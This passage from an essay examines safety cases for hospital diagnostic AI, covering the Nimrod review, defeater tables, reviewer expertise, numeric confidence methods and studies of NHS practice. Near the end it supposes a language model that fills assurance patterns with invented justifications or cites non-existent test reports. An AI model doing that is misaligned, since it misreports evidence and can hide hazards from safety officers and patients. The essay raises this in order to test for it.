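A recent example of her concern was the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The independent adviser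 approved the work without reading the contractor's reports.

A hospital could reason the same way about a diagnostic model it has used for three years without a reported injury. The inference would be weaker than for the aircraft, because a missed cancer, unlike a crash, may never be noticed.

Haddon-Cave suggested calling the documents "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A new name might have changed the tone of some documents, but it would not have fixed the problem that the Nimrod adviser did not read the reports.

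Feakins and colleagues write about safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but much of what they say also applies to diagnosis. They respond to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" (it harms the writers' judgement) and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They think this problem arises when a team writes the argument at the end to justify a finished product. A team that starts the safety case alongside the design can use it to decide what evidence to gather while it can still change the system. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and for which the final tests are only part of the evidence.

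This is a good defense of safety cases done well, but the critics are partly complaining about how often people do them badly, and Feakins and colleagues give no figures on that. Safety arguments for diagnostic models are also particularly likely to be written late, because a hospital usually first encounters a model after its manufacturer has finished it. By then, the hospital can change how it uses the model but not how the manufacturer trained it.

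### Putting the doubts in the argument

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make authors write down the reasons a claim could be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. Version 3 of the GSN standard lets a reviewer add a challenge to any part of a diagram and mark that part as defeated if nobody can answer the challenge. In another notation, eliminative argumentation, the author builds the whole argument by listing doubts and then removing them with evidence.

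For the claim about portable X-rays, a list of doubts might look like this:

| Doubt | Evidence that would remove it | State |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on chest drains | Sensitivity on X-rays without a drain | Open |
| One portable machine gives worse images | Results for each machine | Open |
| The radiologists who set the reference standard overlooked small collapses | CT scans taken on the same day | Partly removed |
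| The tested version differs from the installed one | Matching version numbers | Removed |

A table like this is more useful to reviewers than a diagram in which every branch ends in a test report, because it shows them where to focus their limited time. The hospital can also use it to act on doubts that are still unresolved. For example, until results for X-rays without a drain are available, staff could read every portable X-ray promptly, whatever the model's score.

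However, authors can still choose doubts that they know how to answer. Some users of eliminative argumentation express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified, such as "5 of 6". Leaving the sixth doubt off the list would improve this to "5 of 5" without any change to the system. The list is therefore much more credible if people outside the development team can add to it, including the radiographers and radiologists who will work with the model.

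### Reviewers who know less than the developers

The people who could raise the most useful doubts may not be the ones who review the argument. The risks described in the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* include safety cases becoming a paper exercise, losing touch with everyday practice, or coming from the wrong people. Argument patterns could increase all three risks, because someone who understands neither the model nor the clinic can still fill in every placeholder and produce a diagram that looks complete.

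The English standards give most of the responsibility to the clinical safety officer, who leads the risk management and signs off the result. The manufacturer appoints one officer and the hospital employs another. These officers know the clinical setting and can spot hazards that an engineer would miss, but they are approving work they directed. The hospital's review of the manufacturer's case provides some independence, if its officer has time for it.

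Reviewers may also lack the expertise to judge parts of the argument. A clinician may be able to judge whether missing a collapsed lung is dangerous, but not whether the developers chose their model by trying it repeatedly on the test data. NHS England reports that its focus groups raised concerns about officers' skills and support varying between organisations. Its consultation asked whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to become officers, and which qualifications all officers should have. The qualifications it listed did not include machine learning, although it offered "access to specialist technical expertise" as one form of support.

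Hospitals could make better use of scarce experts by sharing them. At present, 50 hospitals that buy the same model may each read the same assurance case briefly, with nobody examining it in depth. The manufacturer's argument about training data and test results is the same for every customer, so one specialist team could review it thoroughly for all of them. Each hospital would then review only the part that depends on its own patients, equipment and staff.

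Separate confidence arguments also help a reviewer who knows less than the author, because they keep the reasons for trusting a dataset or a test in one place. But the author decides which parts get a confidence argument, and will naturally choose the parts they find doubtful. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to request one for any other part.

The Nimrod adviser shows that independence alone achieves little. Reviewers also need the time to read the evidence and the authority to withhold approval.

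### Can confidence be a number?

Researchers have proposed many ways to express confidence in a safety case as a percentage, typically by asking assessors how sure they are of each low-level claim and combining the answers. A hospital manager might like such a figure when comparing two safety cases.

The conclusion depends heavily on how an assessor combines confidence in separate claims. Suppose a main claim needs five supporting claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the assessor does not know how they are related, it could be anything from 75% to 95%. Suppose the author then splits each claim in two, and the assessor, who tends to give 95% to any claim that looks sound, gives 95% to all ten. If the claims are independent, the probability falls to 60%, although the evidence has not changed.

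Averaging avoids that problem but creates a worse one. If an assessor is certain that nine claims are true and that the tenth is false, the average confidence is 90%. The argument still fails completely if the tenth claim is that the reference standard correctly identifies the disease.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the published proposals in 2017. They found that the proposers usually supported each method with an example in which it gave a plausible result, and rarely tested it in an experiment or against the history of real systems. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible results. They concluded that nobody should rely on these calculations to decide whether to use a critical system until there is better evidence that the methods work.

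Such evidence will be hard to get because researchers would need confidence scores for many systems and reliable records of how each one later performed, and serious failures are rare and often unreported. Other attempts to make arguments more exact also lack testing. Odu and colleagues cite Graydon's earlier survey of 20 studies that proposed writing assurance arguments in formal logic. Most described possible benefits without demonstrating them.

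Some parts of an argument do have well-founded numbers, such as the 95% confidence from a test on 149 urgent cases with no misses. But this 95% accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for doubts about the labels or the clinic, and a reader could easily mistake it for confidence in the whole argument. A written description of each remaining doubt and its possible effect on patients gives the hospital more to act on than a percentage would.

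### Do safety cases improve decisions?

*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) is the most relevant study of practice in England. It drew on three workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers and a review of the clinical safety case reports for 20 national and local systems. The systems were general health IT, such as electronic prescribing, and the standards were earlier versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160.

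Those standards did not specify the argument that a report should contain, so Habli and colleagues drew it in GSN. The top claim is that the health IT system is safe to use in a defined care setting. For the risks in the hazard log, the supporting claim is that the organisation manages and accepts whatever risk remains. A remaining risk is acceptable if it falls within a preset limit or if the clinical benefits outweigh it.

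The study found that risk management was systematic and clinicians were closely involved, but that hazard analysis needed more depth and clarity and organisations gave safety work too little support. The weakness in hazard analysis is serious because the argument covers only the hazards in the log. Habli and colleagues said detailed evidence was hard to produce because healthcare is changeable and funding was insufficient.

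They called the lack of published examples of credible safety cases a major deficit. The prostate safety case published in 2025 partly fills this gap, but it lacks the evidence for its lowest-level claims.

Two of the study's five authors, White and Harrison, worked in the NHS Digital team behind the standards, and the official entry for DCB0160 lists both among the people responsible for it. Their involvement gave the study access and detailed knowledge, but it also meant the evaluation was not independent. Because the study examined documents and opinions, it cannot show whether the safety cases changed any decision or prevented any harm.

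Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied clinical teams more closely. Between 2011 and 2016, the Safer Clinical Systems programme asked teams at nine hospital sites to write safety cases for care pathways, such as prescribing for emergency patients or treating sepsis. The researchers conducted 143 interviews and analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced. A fourteenth was due, but one site struggled in the programme's second phase and did not produce it.

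Writing the safety cases helped the teams find hazards, including some nobody had noticed before. By the end of the programme, most participants saw value in the approach and particularly liked having the state of a whole pathway in a single document. Some senior leaders were less convinced and thought their existing risk registers served much the same purpose.

The teams struggled with the usual safety-case claim that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Many of the hazards they found came from staffing, IT or the way the hospital worked, which a ward team could not fix. Some teams instead used the safety case to ask senior leaders for help. The leaders then had to choose between hazards that might cause harm in future and problems that had already injured patients, and even the hospital's board could not control some of the hazards.

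Among the cases with data, the number of hazards ranged from 5 to 99, and the full submissions ran from 14 to 360 pages. A low hazard count could mean that the pathway is safe or that the analysis was shallow, and a reviewer would need to know the pathway well to tell which.

These results suggest that a safety case in a hospital is most useful for finding and explaining risks, and less reliable as proof that the risks are acceptable. They come from a setting with no regulator and no machine-learning models, so they may not apply to a diagnostic product. A manufacturer has more control over its product than a ward team has over its hospital, but it also has a commercial reason to play down the risks it finds.

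Neither study compared decisions or patient outcomes with and without a safety case. The survey by Oskrochi and colleagues shows which organisations have assured most of their technologies, so researchers could start by comparing those organisations' records of IT incidents with those of other organisations. Habli and colleagues cite existing incident data from a review of 850 health IT events reported in England between 2005 and 2011, of which 68% were hazardous and 3% involved harm to patients, including three deaths. But an organisation that takes safety cases seriously probably also reports more of its incidents, so it could look less safe than one that does neither.

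### Language models that fill in patterns

Writing a safety case for a large system by hand takes months. Odu, Belle and colleagues mention an air traffic control case that may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents (*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, 2024). They tested whether language models could do some of this work.

They first translated GSN patterns into rules in a fixed logical form that specify each pattern's elements and how they connect. For the X-ray pattern, one rule would specify that the strategy supports the top goal, and another that each subgroup needs its own goal beneath the strategy. They then had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo generate assurance cases from the rules.

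Both models could produce cases that complied with the patterns, but they handled some pattern-specific relationships poorly. Odu and colleagues judged them less capable than human experts and recommended a semi-automatic approach, in which people work with the model's output. Both models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so these structural errors may now be rare.

The experiment's main limitation is that compliance with a pattern corresponds only to the structural step of a review, and better models would not change that. A case can follow the pattern perfectly while its evidence fails to support its claims. To measure accuracy in a way that matters for safety, researchers would have to check whether each generated claim is true of the system and whether the cited evidence exists and supports the claim.

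Justifications are a particular concern. The X-ray pattern has a placeholder for the reason for choosing the subgroups, where the hospital should record a decision that somebody made after thinking about the patients. A language model can write an equally convincing reason when nobody has thought about the question. The reviewer would then see a completed element, whereas an empty one would have revealed the gap.

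A manufacturer could test for this by withholding a document, such as the results for portable X-rays, and asking the model to complete the pattern. A trustworthy tool would mark that goal as undeveloped. One that cited a plausible but non-existent test report would be dangerous, especially for a safety officer with three days for each product.

Language models may be safer for critiquing assurance arguments than for writing them. Odu and colleagues describe related work in which researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify defeaters in assurance cases. If the model raises an unfounded doubt, the reviewer loses a few minutes dismissing it, whereas an invented justification could hide a hazard. A model could also read all 400 documents behind a large case, which few human reviewers have time to do, and point out contradictions between them.
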